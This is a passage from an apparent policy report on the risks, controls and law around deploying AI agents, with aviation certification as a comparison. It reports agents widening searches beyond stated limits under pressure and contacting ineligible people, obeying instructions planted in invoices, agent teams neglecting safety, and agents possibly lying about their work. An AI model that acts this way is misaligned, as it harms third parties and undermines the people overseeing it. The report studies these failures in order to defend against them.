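| None | 15 of 15 | No check | 13 of 15 |
| All four | 0 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 15 |
| All except the restricted search | 11 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 15 |
| Only the log and the check before sending | 15 of 15 | 2 to 12 | 0 of 15 |

Voroshilov describes each control as sufficient by itself, but the results support this only for the check before sending. The log did not change the agent's behaviour, and the restricted search and repeated purpose were never tested without the check. With the check alone, the agent kept trying to send forbidden emails and took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 under all four controls. In two runs it reached nobody. A payments agent with only this check might leave legitimate suppliers unpaid.

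A check is only as reliable as the records it uses. Even without pressure from the manager, about 10% of the agent's recipients were people the firm could not show to be eligible, because duplicate records contradicted each other. If a fraudster persuaded the bank's staff to change a supplier's record, the check would approve the fraudulent payment and block the genuine one.

The experiment has other limits. Its only author has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance, and alone judged what counted as a breach. The firm, the records and the manager's messages were all invented. Nearly all the runs used one model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat. In two further runs, GPT-4o also widened the search, but those runs were cut off early and the controls were never tested on that model. By the rule of three, fifteen runs without a breach are compatible with a failure rate of up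 to about 20%. The study is good evidence that this failure can happen and that simple controls can prevent it, but it can't show how often agents break the rules in real firms.

### Human review

Some mismatches are innocent, because suppliers sometimes change banks. An employee can check by calling the supplier on a number the bank already has, which neither the model nor its testers can do. Human review is best kept for cases like this, where a person can get information the software doesn't have.

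In the earlier example, an employee approved every payment. With 10,000 invoices a month and 20 working days, that is 500 approvals a day, or more than eight hours' work at one minute each. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary systems, one requiring five approvals a day and the other 500. The second has more oversight but a worse outcome, because a tired reviewer approves the malicious action along with the routine ones. If the employee reviewed only invoices that gave a new account number, and these were 1% of the bank's total, there would be five a day.

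The comparison is only an illustration, but other research suggests the same thing. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests, and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the request showed a command without making its effects clear. These reports show that many people stop reviewing when an agent asks too often, though reports of failures can't show how often review succeeds.

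The FSB's final guidance calls for clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. Microsoft also wants agents to refer only uncertain or higher-impact actions to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). But if the trigger misses a dangerous payment, nobody will look at it. The bank could reduce this risk by also reviewing a small random sample of the payments that don't set off the trigger.

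Even five requests a day could make an employee complacent. On the earlier figures, the model follows a planted instruction about once every five months, during which the employee would see about 500 genuine changes of account. Requiring someone to telephone the supplier every time is safer than relying on the employee to notice an odd request. The employee should also see the original invoice and both account numbers rather than the agent's summary, since Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit reviewers with harmless-looking summaries, as the *Singapore Consensus* also reports.

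Reviewing items one at a time can also miss faults that aren't visible in any single item. In the Hong Kong experiment, every email the agent sent was well written and contained correct figures, so a compliance officer reading them would have missed the fault, which was in the list of recipients. An approver at the bank could likewise accept two genuine-looking invoices for the same delivery unless the screen showed them together.

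### Logging and monitoring

A log may not prevent the first wrong payment, but it can help the bank prevent later ones. The bank knows what normal activity looks like. If a supplier has sent one $4,000 invoice every month for years, the bank should question a second one in the same week. Freshfields (2026) suggests that payment firms combine the user's original instruction with the agent's identity and transaction history to tell whether an agent is doing its job or behaving abnormally.

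Monitoring should cover what the agent searches for as well as what it does. When its limits were stated, the Hong Kong agent widened its search in all 15 runs under the six complaints but contacted ineligible people in only four. An alert on widened searches would have caught those four runs and 11 in which no harm followed. A bank might welcome the extra alerts because they would show where managers were pressuring the agent, but staff who saw too many would start to ignore them.

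Even an accurate log, written by separate software rather than by the agent, has limits. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) point out that a complete and signed record can describe a wrong answer, and that a record of retrieving a document doesn't show that the document supported the result. Both authors work for the organisation whose system they evaluate, but these points don't depend on their results. For example, a log might show that the agent opened the right order before paying an invoice, but the bank would still need to compare the amounts on the order and the invoice.

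### The means to stop and recover

The effects of agents' payments are immediate and can be hard to reverse, as the World Economic Forum's *How Do We Regulate Payments When It’s AI Agents Spending the Money?* warns. If an agent makes r payments a minute, each of at most L dollars, and staff take t minutes to notice a fault and stop it, the bank can lose up to

r × t × L.

At six payments a minute and $10,000 per payment, a 20-minute delay could cost $1.2 million. A faster alarm shortens the delay, and a lower payment limit reduces the amount lost per payment. Holding overnight payments until morning helps more than either, because the bank can cancel all 120 payments before any money leaves.

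The safest way to stop the agent is to cancel its access at the payment system, because an agent told to stop might misread the message or finish the current batch first. The Asian Banker's *How much authority should banks give AI agents* explains that Singapore's voluntary framework for agents asks organisations to define in advance when an agent must stop, seek approval or refer a matter to someone else. Three of the IBM interviewees had set time limits so that an agent stopped if it or one of its tools took too long.

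Stopping the agent can also cause problems. If it marks an invoice as paid before it sends the money, stopping it between the two steps leaves the supplier unpaid. If it sends the money first, it may pay the supplier again when it is restarted. The bank therefore needs a way to reconcile its records, and staff who still know how to pay invoices by hand. Recovering money sent to a fraudster also depends on the receiving bank, which may not be able to freeze the money before it is gone.

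### Responsibility within teams of agents

The bank might divide the work among several agents, one to read invoices, another to match them to orders, and a third to send the money. Each could do its own task correctly while none checked whether the payment as a whole made sense. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by giving the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of agents with one project manager and eight programmers.

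In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to meet both goals, so the researchers could see which one the agents sacrificed. In the other task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between limiting misinformation and attracting views.

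Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's sepsis software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. The bank therefore can't predict from a test of one agent how a team using the same model will behave, and a team's good result on one task may not carry over to another.

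Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task. The 16% could be due to chance, and something else must explain most of the news gap.

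The table shows how many percentage points each of several changes added to the team's average safety score across the five models. The last row shows the effect of replacing the team with one agent.

| Change | Sepsis software | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

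The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any part of it. The safety document stated the system's safety requirements, and the project manager wrote it before dividing up the work. The two together were the most reliable remedy. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. All the agents used Claude models, so teams built on other models might respond differently.

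One lesson for the bank is to make one agent responsible for the complete payment and give it the bank's rules in writing. A fraudster would gain the most by deceiving that agent if it could change everything the others do, so the bank could let it block payments but not create or alter them. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, and a lead agent with less authority might be less effective. On the news task, a single agent did better than any version of the team, which is a good reason not to create a team unless the work requires one.

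### What the builders of agents report

Many of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed found agents harder to control than the Hong Kong results might suggest. Thirteen of the 35 struggled because agents were too new for mature controls to exist. Seventeen worried that the available controls were inconsistent, and six acknowledged that controls often reduced a risk without removing it.

These numbers come from open interviews at one company, so they count only the people who raised a subject. The 22 who didn't mention immature controls may have had the same problem. All the interviewees had already worked on reducing the risks of agents, which probably made them more aware of the difficulties than most builders are.

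The two studies may differ because they required different kinds of checks. Voroshilov's limits corresponded to database fields, and software can easily check whether a person is a client or has consented. Several of the IBM interviewees needed to check things that no database contains, such as whether an agent's explanation supported its recommendation or whether its answer to a legal question was correct. They often used another model to check these things. One complained that this meant "introducing another point of failure", because the second model is unpredictable too.

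Twenty-two interviewees said that controls added to engineering costs, and nine said that they postponed the work because of time pressure. Fifteen said they had limited responsibility for risks in parts that other teams had built, or that they considered outside their role. A bank that buys its agent from a vendor could have the same difficulty, since the vendor may not let it change the agent's instructions or see a full log.

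### Where the deployer's means are enough

Deployers can control a risk well if they can state the limit exactly, enforce it with ordinary software, and afford the losses it doesn't prevent. For the bank, this covers payments to unknown accounts, payments above a set amount, and access to records that the agent doesn't need. These controls still work when the model is wrong for a reason nobody has discovered. They also cost much less than testing a model, although some firms are too small to run even these.

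Deployers have less control when a limit on an agent requires judgement. A bank's records don't show whether a consultant's invoice is fair for the advice given, and neither a second model nor a hurried employee can reliably judge that. Deployers also can't remove a fault in the model itself. A bank can cap the loss from an agent that occasionally lies about its work, but only the developer can retrain the model.

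Incentives also affect which risks people prioritize. The people Lee and colleagues interviewed focused on risks that threatened their product's performance, its adoption or the business, and paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses and violations of users' privacy. A bank will probably take care to prevent payment errors that cost it money. It has less reason to spend heavily on preventing an error that delays a small supplier's payment by a month, even if the supplier then can't pay its own staff.

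## What the law requires of deployers

A legal duty can give a bank a reason to prevent errors that cost other people money. The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers as well as developers, but the most demanding ones cover only "high-risk" systems and don't apply until the end of 2027. Banking, health and cybersecurity laws already bind many of the same organisations, whether or not they use AI.

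### Which deployers and which systems

The bank is the deployer of its payments agent, and the employees who work with the agent are not separate deployers. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that the bank remains the deployer if contractors run the system on its behalf. A freelance illustrator who regularly earns money with an image generator is also a deployer. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act can also apply to companies outside the EU if someone uses their system's output in the EU.

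A system is high-risk under the Act if it is for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or assessing whether a person is creditworthy. Lawyers often call these systems "stand-alone". A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an independent body must assess the product before sale. This is the case for many medical devices.

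The bank's payments agent and the software firm's coding agent are probably not high-risk by either route. The hospital's referral tool may well be high-risk as a medical device, although it had the fewest harmful events from planted instructions in the earlier example. The Act classifies systems by purpose, and a misplaced referral can kill a patient. Classifying by purpose is a defensible way to set priorities, but it leaves the Act doing little for a small supplier whose payment is misdirected.

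### Running a high-risk system

Suppose the referral tool is high-risk and the hospital bought it from a vendor, which is the system's provider. Under Article 26, the hospital must take measures to ensure that staff use the tool according to the vendor's instructions. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the tool's input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

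The hospital must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the tool and inform the vendor and the national authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, such as a death, it must immediately inform the vendor and then the authority. Article 26 does not require the hospital to inform the company that trained the underlying model, though that company may need the report most if the model is at fault.

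Article 26 gives national authorities some influence over b, the share of a model's errors that the deployer's checks miss, mainly through the duty of oversight. But that duty covers who the overseers are, not how many cases they handle. The approver who cleared forty payments in ten minutes could have had all the competence, training and authority that the Act requires. A regulator might, with good reason, read the Act's requirement of "necessary support" to include enough time.

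### Impact assessments and disclosure

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Recital 96 gives banks and insurers as examples.

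The assessment must cover much of what a model tester can't find out. It must describe the process in which the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer. It must also cover human oversight and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer must send the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment to the national authority but doesn't have to wait for approval. It will use a standard template, which the Commission has published in draft for comment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that member states may impose a stricter duty on public bodies, whereas the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers. If so, a government could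 require its hospitals to examine a referral tool more strictly, but it couldn't add requirements for the tool's vendor.

Article 50 also applies to systems that aren't high-risk. Deployers must tell people when they use AI to recognise their emotions or to sort them into categories by biometric data. They must disclose deepfakes in a way people can see or hear, so the provider's invisible, machine-readable mark isn't enough. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The bank would have to label AI-written commentary on the economy if it published the commentary without review.

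The Commission defines this review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, so a spell-check doesn't count. Article 26 has no comparable test for the people who oversee high-risk systems. That is odd, because superficial review will usually do more harm when the output is a loan refusal than when it is an article.

### What the developer has to pass on

A deployer can't follow the instructions, choose suitable data or recognise a fault unless the provider has told it how the system should behave. Article 13 therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and foreseeable risks. The instructions must also explain the oversight measures, the necessary maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

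Accurate instructions can still mislead. Suppose that a vendor's loan-assessment system wrongly rejects 4% of creditworthy applicants. In the vendor's test data, 5% of those applicants had recently moved to the country. The system wrongly rejected 15% of them, because they had short credit histories, and 3.4% of everyone else. If recent arrivals make up 30% of the bank's creditworthy applicants, the bank's error rate will be

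0.30 × 15% + 0.70 × 3.4% = 6.9%.

Out of 10,000 creditworthy applicants, the bank would turn away about 690 instead of the 400 it expected. It could foresee this only if the vendor gave separate figures for each group, and Article 13 requires these only "when appropriate". Monitoring is a poor substitute, because the bank doesn't normally find out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

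The vendor depends in turn on the company that trained the model. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build systems on those models, but not to those companies' customers. Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must also agree in writing what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. This requirement exempts free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models. It is unclear how a vendor would get such an agreement from a developer whose open-weight model it had downloaded.

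Documentation can also become outdated when a company modifies a general-purpose model. If the change is too small to make the company the model's provider, neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must ensure that the change complies, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Arguably, nobody has to update the documentation.

The law entitles the bank to even less information about its payments agent. Article 13 covers only high-risk systems, and the agent is not one, so the bank will have to obtain test results and details of known weaknesses through its contract with the supplier.

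### A recruitment tool in a municipality

*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes a case in which a provider's risk assessment left important matters to the deployer. A municipality was considering an AI tool for hiring. The tool interviewed applicants by chat, and separate software scored each answer and combined the scores into a ranked list. The vendor had classified the tool as high-risk and described its intended use as supporting recruiters, who would make the decisions themselves.

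The vendor's tests had found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in the most commonly used scoring models. The design made such bias less likely, because each model received only one translated answer from the applicant. But outsourced human assessors did some of the scoring, and they read the whole interview. The recruiters' screen didn't show whether a person or a model had produced a score. Recruiters also couldn't change the scores, so disagreeing with the ranking took much more work than accepting it.

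The vendor's risk assessment focused on the accuracy and fairness of the models. It didn't fully address the human scoring or the recruiters' likely tendency to accept the ranking, and it left some responsibilities unassigned. Brännström and colleagues thought these risks might pass to the municipality in practice.

The size of the risks would depend on where in its hiring process the municipality used the tool. For jobs with many applicants, recruiters already screened applications, watched recorded video interviews and matched people to vacancies. The researchers compared three ways of adding the tool to this process.

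| Use of the tool | What recruiters would still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter applicants before the usual process, then discard the scores | Assess everyone who passed the filter | Recruiters may not check borderline exclusions |
| Score applicants alongside the video interviews | Assess applicants with both results in front of them | No rule for reconciling the two results |
| Replace the video interviews and produce the shortlist | Choose from the shortlist | Little information with which to challenge the ranking |

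In all three arrangements, the vendor could truthfully say that recruiters made the final decision, and the models' test results would be the same. Brännström and colleagues observe that the stated purpose both promoted human oversight and moved responsibility away from the vendor.

Article 26 could require the municipality to appoint competent recruiters, but the vendor would have to add a button that let them correct a score. The municipality would have to decide how many applicants each recruiter handled. Brännström and colleagues suggest that vendors could state the intended purpose more precisely and accept responsibility for particular parts of the decision. This seems better than a general promise that a human will decide.

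The evidence comes from one case, so it can't show how common such gaps are. The researchers were testing their own assessment method, and one of them co-owns the auditing firm involved. Confidentiality prevented them from quoting the documents or interviews. Within three months, the study had led the municipality to introduce new checkpoints and ways of recording who was responsible for what. The old process also carried risk, because its video interviews gave considerable weight to how applicants looked and spoke.

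### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on the provider's much heavier duties, including technical documentation and a formal assessment that the system complies with the Act. Under Article 25, this happens if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

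A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Setting a different cut-off score within the range the provider allows shouldn't count as substantial, but retraining the system on the bank's own loans might. The intended purpose includes what the provider promises in sales material. If a provider advertises its chatbot as suitable for assessing borrowers, a bank that uses it that way has a good argument that it hasn't changed the purpose.

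The original provider must normally help the new one. The 2026 amendments specify that this help can include documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use of its system owes no help. If a manager at the bank used a general-purpose assistant from such a provider to score loan applicants, the bank could acquire all the duties of a provider with almost none of the information needed to perform them.

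The difference between adjusting an AI system and substantially modifying it will matter to many companies, because AI systems change often. In June 2026, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* reported that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

### Dates and enforcement

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Digital Omnibus became law in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

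| Rules that affect deployers | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Staff AI literacy; prohibited uses of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency under Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| New prohibitions on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

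The main reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management by providers. The Commission had wanted to tie the start date to the standards, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, as CERRE explains.

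A deployer may avoid the new rules for longer by adopting a system before they apply. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply. A bank that installs a loan-assessment system in November 2027 could therefore have far fewer obligations under the Act than one that waits for a newer product in January 2028.

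The literacy duty binds every deployer, including the software firm. Deployers must take measures to help staff understand the AI they use, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *AI literacy* that companies don't need certificates or standard courses. It recommends keeping records, because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if harm results.

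National market surveillance authorities enforce these rules, except for systems that the AI Office supervises. Financial supervisors will generally enforce them for high-risk systems that banks use in their regulated business. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and breaches of Article 26 will carry the same maximum. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that enforcement priorities and market surveillance were on the agenda when the European AI Board met on 17 September.

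### Duties that don't depend on the AI Act

Article 26 does not cover the payments agent, but financial supervisors still oversee the bank's use of it. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations when it buys technology from someone else. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects the larger banks covered by its 2023 principles on model risk to hold bought-in models to the same standards as their own and to validate how they use them. A supervisor can therefore ask how the bank knows that a model works for its own customers, which is a more useful question than whether staff followed the vendor's instructions.

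A hospital owes its patients a duty of care whatever tools it uses. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), the UK Supreme Court found a hospital trust negligent after a receptionist gave a man with a head injury a misleading waiting time and he went home. The court made no distinction between clerical and medical staff in deciding whether the duty existed. A hospital probably couldn't avoid the duty by giving the clerical work to software. NHS standards in England also require both the manufacturer of health software and the organisation deploying it to assess the clinical risks. The deployer's assessment covers local matters, such as who reads the letters the software ranks lowest.

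Cybersecurity regulations from 2018 require British operators of essential services, including energy, water and health, to take proportionate measures to protect the systems their services depend on. Operators must also report within 72 hours any incident that significantly disrupts a service. If an agent with too many permissions deleted a hospital's appointment records, the hospital might have to report it even though nobody had attacked the system. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced, would also require an initial notice within 24 hours.

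American states and cities mostly regulate particular decisions. New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit before they use automated tools to screen candidates. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will require many businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to give notice and often a way to opt out. In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law on deployers of high-risk AI but postponed it before it took effect, as the EU did with its own rules.

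These laws apply more widely than Article 26 because they usually don't depend on how the AI Act classifies a system. But a sector regulator normally gets its information from the deployer, and a bank can't hand over test results that its vendor never gave it.

### A bank adopts a loan-assessment system

Suppose a bank in the EU buys a newly released system in early 2028 to score applications for personal loans. The system is high-risk because it assesses individuals' creditworthiness. It wouldn't be high-risk if the bank used it only for loans to companies, or only to detect fraud.

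| Stage | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Before first use | Assess the effect on fundamental rights and notify the authority; do a data protection impact assessment; appoint and train the people who will oversee the system |
| For each application | Tell the applicant that the bank uses a high-risk AI system; provide relevant input data |
| During use | Monitor the system and keep its logs under the rules of financial-services law |
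| If a risk or serious incident appears | Suspend the system if using it as instructed may be dangerous; inform the vendor and the authority |

Before signing, the bank should check that the vendor's stated purpose covers personal loans and ask for error rates for the groups likely to apply. If it wants to offer the system under its own brand, it should expect to become the provider.

Article 26 treats a bank as having met its monitoring duty if it complies with financial-services rules on internal governance. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but those rules must cover failures that older credit models didn't have, such as a language model being influenced by text an applicant wrote. The provision mentions only monitoring, so the bank shouldn't assume it also removes the duties to suspend the system and report incidents.

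The bank must also decide how much its loan officers will rely on the score. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relies heavily on it. A loan officer who follows nearly every recommendation may therefore give the bank little legal protection. The EU's consumer credit rules, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also entitle applicants to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. The reviewer needs the power to overturn the score, which the recruiters in the municipality lacked.

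The bank must update its rights assessment if the process, the affected groups or the risks change. A new underlying model could change the risks without visibly changing the software, so the contract should require the vendor to notify the bank before replacing the model, provide new error rates and allow time to test the system on past applications.

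## Approving a design and approving its operator in aviation and nuclear power

A bank that relies on its vendor's tests is in a similar position to an airline that flies aircraft designed by another company, or an electricity company that buys its reactor from an engineering firm. Regulators in those industries give two separate approvals. A design approval covers a product's design, whoever uses it, while an operating approval permits a particular organisation to run the technology. Even an airline with an excellent safety record can't carry passengers in an unapproved type of aircraft, and a company that buys an approved aircraft still needs an operating approval before it can run an airline.

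### From a design to an airline

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves both designs and operators. A new airliner first needs a type certificate, which covers the design. The FAA says it reviews the design and the manufacturer's methods for showing that the design meets the rules, tests the aircraft on the ground and in flight, and evaluates the maintenance the aircraft will need. Certification takes five to nine years for a new type and usually three to five for a changed version of an existing one.

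Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft*, the agency may issue one if the aircraft is eligible and in a condition for safe operation. A separate check is necessary because a factory can build a sound design badly. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight because the bolts meant to secure it were missing.

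The airline itself needs an air carrier certificate. The FAA's *Introduction to Certification* divides the certification process into five phases. Inspectors examine the design of the airline's procedures in the third phase, then watch the airline carry them out in the fourth, including on proving flights. They also check that each aircraft conforms to its type design. The airline must train its crews, maintain its aircraft and run a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards and controlling the risks. After issuing the certificate, the FAA continues to review whether these measures work.

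| Approval | Holder | What the FAA decides | Comparable question about the bank's payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Manufacturer | Whether the design meets the safety rules | What did tests of the model find? |
| Airworthiness certificate | Owner of one aircraft | Whether this aircraft is safe to fly | Is the bank running the version that testers examined? |
| Air carrier certificate | Airline | Whether the airline can operate safely | Can the bank limit, monitor and stop the agent? |
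| Pilot's certificate | Pilot | Whether the pilot is competent | Can the employee who approves payments recognise a bad one? |

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of the FAA's fourth phase for deployers, so no official has to watch the hospital's staff use the referral tool before patients depend on it. The vendor may also have replaced the model since the tests, or the bank may have attached its own add-on. Such changes are easy to overlook because unmodified copies of a model are identical, but checking for them takes far less work than repeating the tests.

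### Defect reports and directives

The regulator continues to oversee a design after approving it. An older National Academies report describes work on aircraft already in service as the FAA certification staff's highest priority, ahead of new certificates, because it has the most immediate effect on safety.

If an airline's mechanics find a serious defect, such as a failed flight control, the airline must normally report it to the FAA within 96 hours. The manufacturer must report certain defects within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. Airlines also tell the manufacturer, which usually has to design the repair. If the FAA concludes that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share the unsafe condition, it issues an airworthiness directive. The directive may require an inspection, a new part or a different procedure, and nobody may operate an affected aircraft without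 complying.

A directive binds every operator even when the fault lies in the design. The EU's AI Office can't bind operators this way. Suppose it discovered that a model obeyed planted instructions mainly in scanned documents. It could order the developer to correct or restrict the model, but it couldn't order every bank to stop giving scanned invoices to its payments agent until the correction was ready. Financial supervisors could order their own banks to stop, but only if someone told them about the problem.

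### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending the type certificate of a 1967 aircraft. Boeing had fitted larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wing met the air, but MCAS relied on only one.

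The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what happened when that sensor was wrong. On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, its false readings caused MCAS to push the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the flight deck recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. After landing, the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches.

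A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next day. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times during the 13-minute flight, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots of the procedure that used the switches, but it didn't mention MCAS by name. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. That crew did cut the power, but they couldn't move the stabilizer by hand and appear to have switched the power back on. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash.

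Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and correct it. Federal guidance allowed four seconds for the response. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". The House Committee found that Boeing didn't tell the FAA about this.

Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so most of the pilots had no way to know the system existed. It wanted pilots who already flew earlier 737s to qualify on the MAX without a simulator session, which would save its customers money. According to Euronews (2019), Indonesia's final accident report concluded that the Lion Air pilots had never been told how to respond quickly to MCAS malfunctions.

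### How far the FAA delegated its review

American law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. By the end of the 737 MAX's certification, the agency had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. The FAA says that it has never allowed companies to certify themselves, that delegation dates from the 1920s, and that its own engineers and test pilots tested MCAS in flight.

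Those flights are a weak defence because the danger came from a false sensor reading combined with a crew that had never heard of MCAS, and a test pilot who knows the system can't show how such a crew would react. The House report is harsher, blaming "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and the agency's excessive closeness to Boeing. Only the committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but its criticism of the sensor, the manuals and the assumptions about pilots doesn't depend on party politics.

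Some delegation is unavoidable. The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors and other professionals to oversee nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers. The AI Office has far fewer and will rely even more on tests that developers run. The Office could sensibly examine new kinds of capability directly and leave developers to repeat familiar tests. It should also protect the employees who run those tests. Since 2022, the FAA has required manufacturers with delegated powers to investigate and report any interference with staff who act on its behalf.

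### Which approval failed

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. They treated Boeing as the catalyst but thought the accident wouldn't have happened without the other factors. The table groups the main failures in both crashes by where someone could have prevented them.

| Where the failure lay | What went wrong |
|---|---|
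| Design and its approval | One faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, which could then act repeatedly; Boeing and the FAA relied on an unrealistically quick response from pilots |
| Operation | Lion Air couldn't show that its mechanic had tested the replacement sensor properly |
| Passage of information | Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the slow test pilot or tell airlines about MCAS; the Lion Air captain didn't record how the crew had regained control |

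Poor maintenance helps explain why the Lion Air sensor was faulty, but the Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problem before its last flight. Sensors fail occasionally in any large fleet. Airlines could have made such failures rarer through better maintenance, but only a design change could prevent one failed sensor from endangering the aircraft.

In the earlier formula, N × e × h × b, a false sensor reading corresponds to a planted instruction. MCAS acted on the reading and the pilots were the last check, so b is the chance that they failed to recover. The design depended on b being very small. Crews failed to recover on two of the three flights described above, and the third crew had help from an extra pilot. If crews failed independently and only 1% of the time, the chance of at least two failures in three flights would be about one in 3,400. Three flights can't establish the true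 rate, but they are enough to reject the assumption that b was very small.

A developer could easily repeat this error with AI by arguing that its payments agent is safe because an employee approves every transfer. That is a claim about b, and a test of the model provides no evidence for it. The evaluation authority should ask for trials with ordinary accounts staff, because an expert who has come to look for fraud will do much better. The staff would see a few fraudulent payments among hundreds of genuine ones, without knowing when to expect them.

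The emergency directive reached operators quickly, but like the original approval, it relied on pilots to overcome a design fault under pressure. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a correction, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Prompt reports are of limited value unless the regulator has decided how much risk should lead it to suspend a product.

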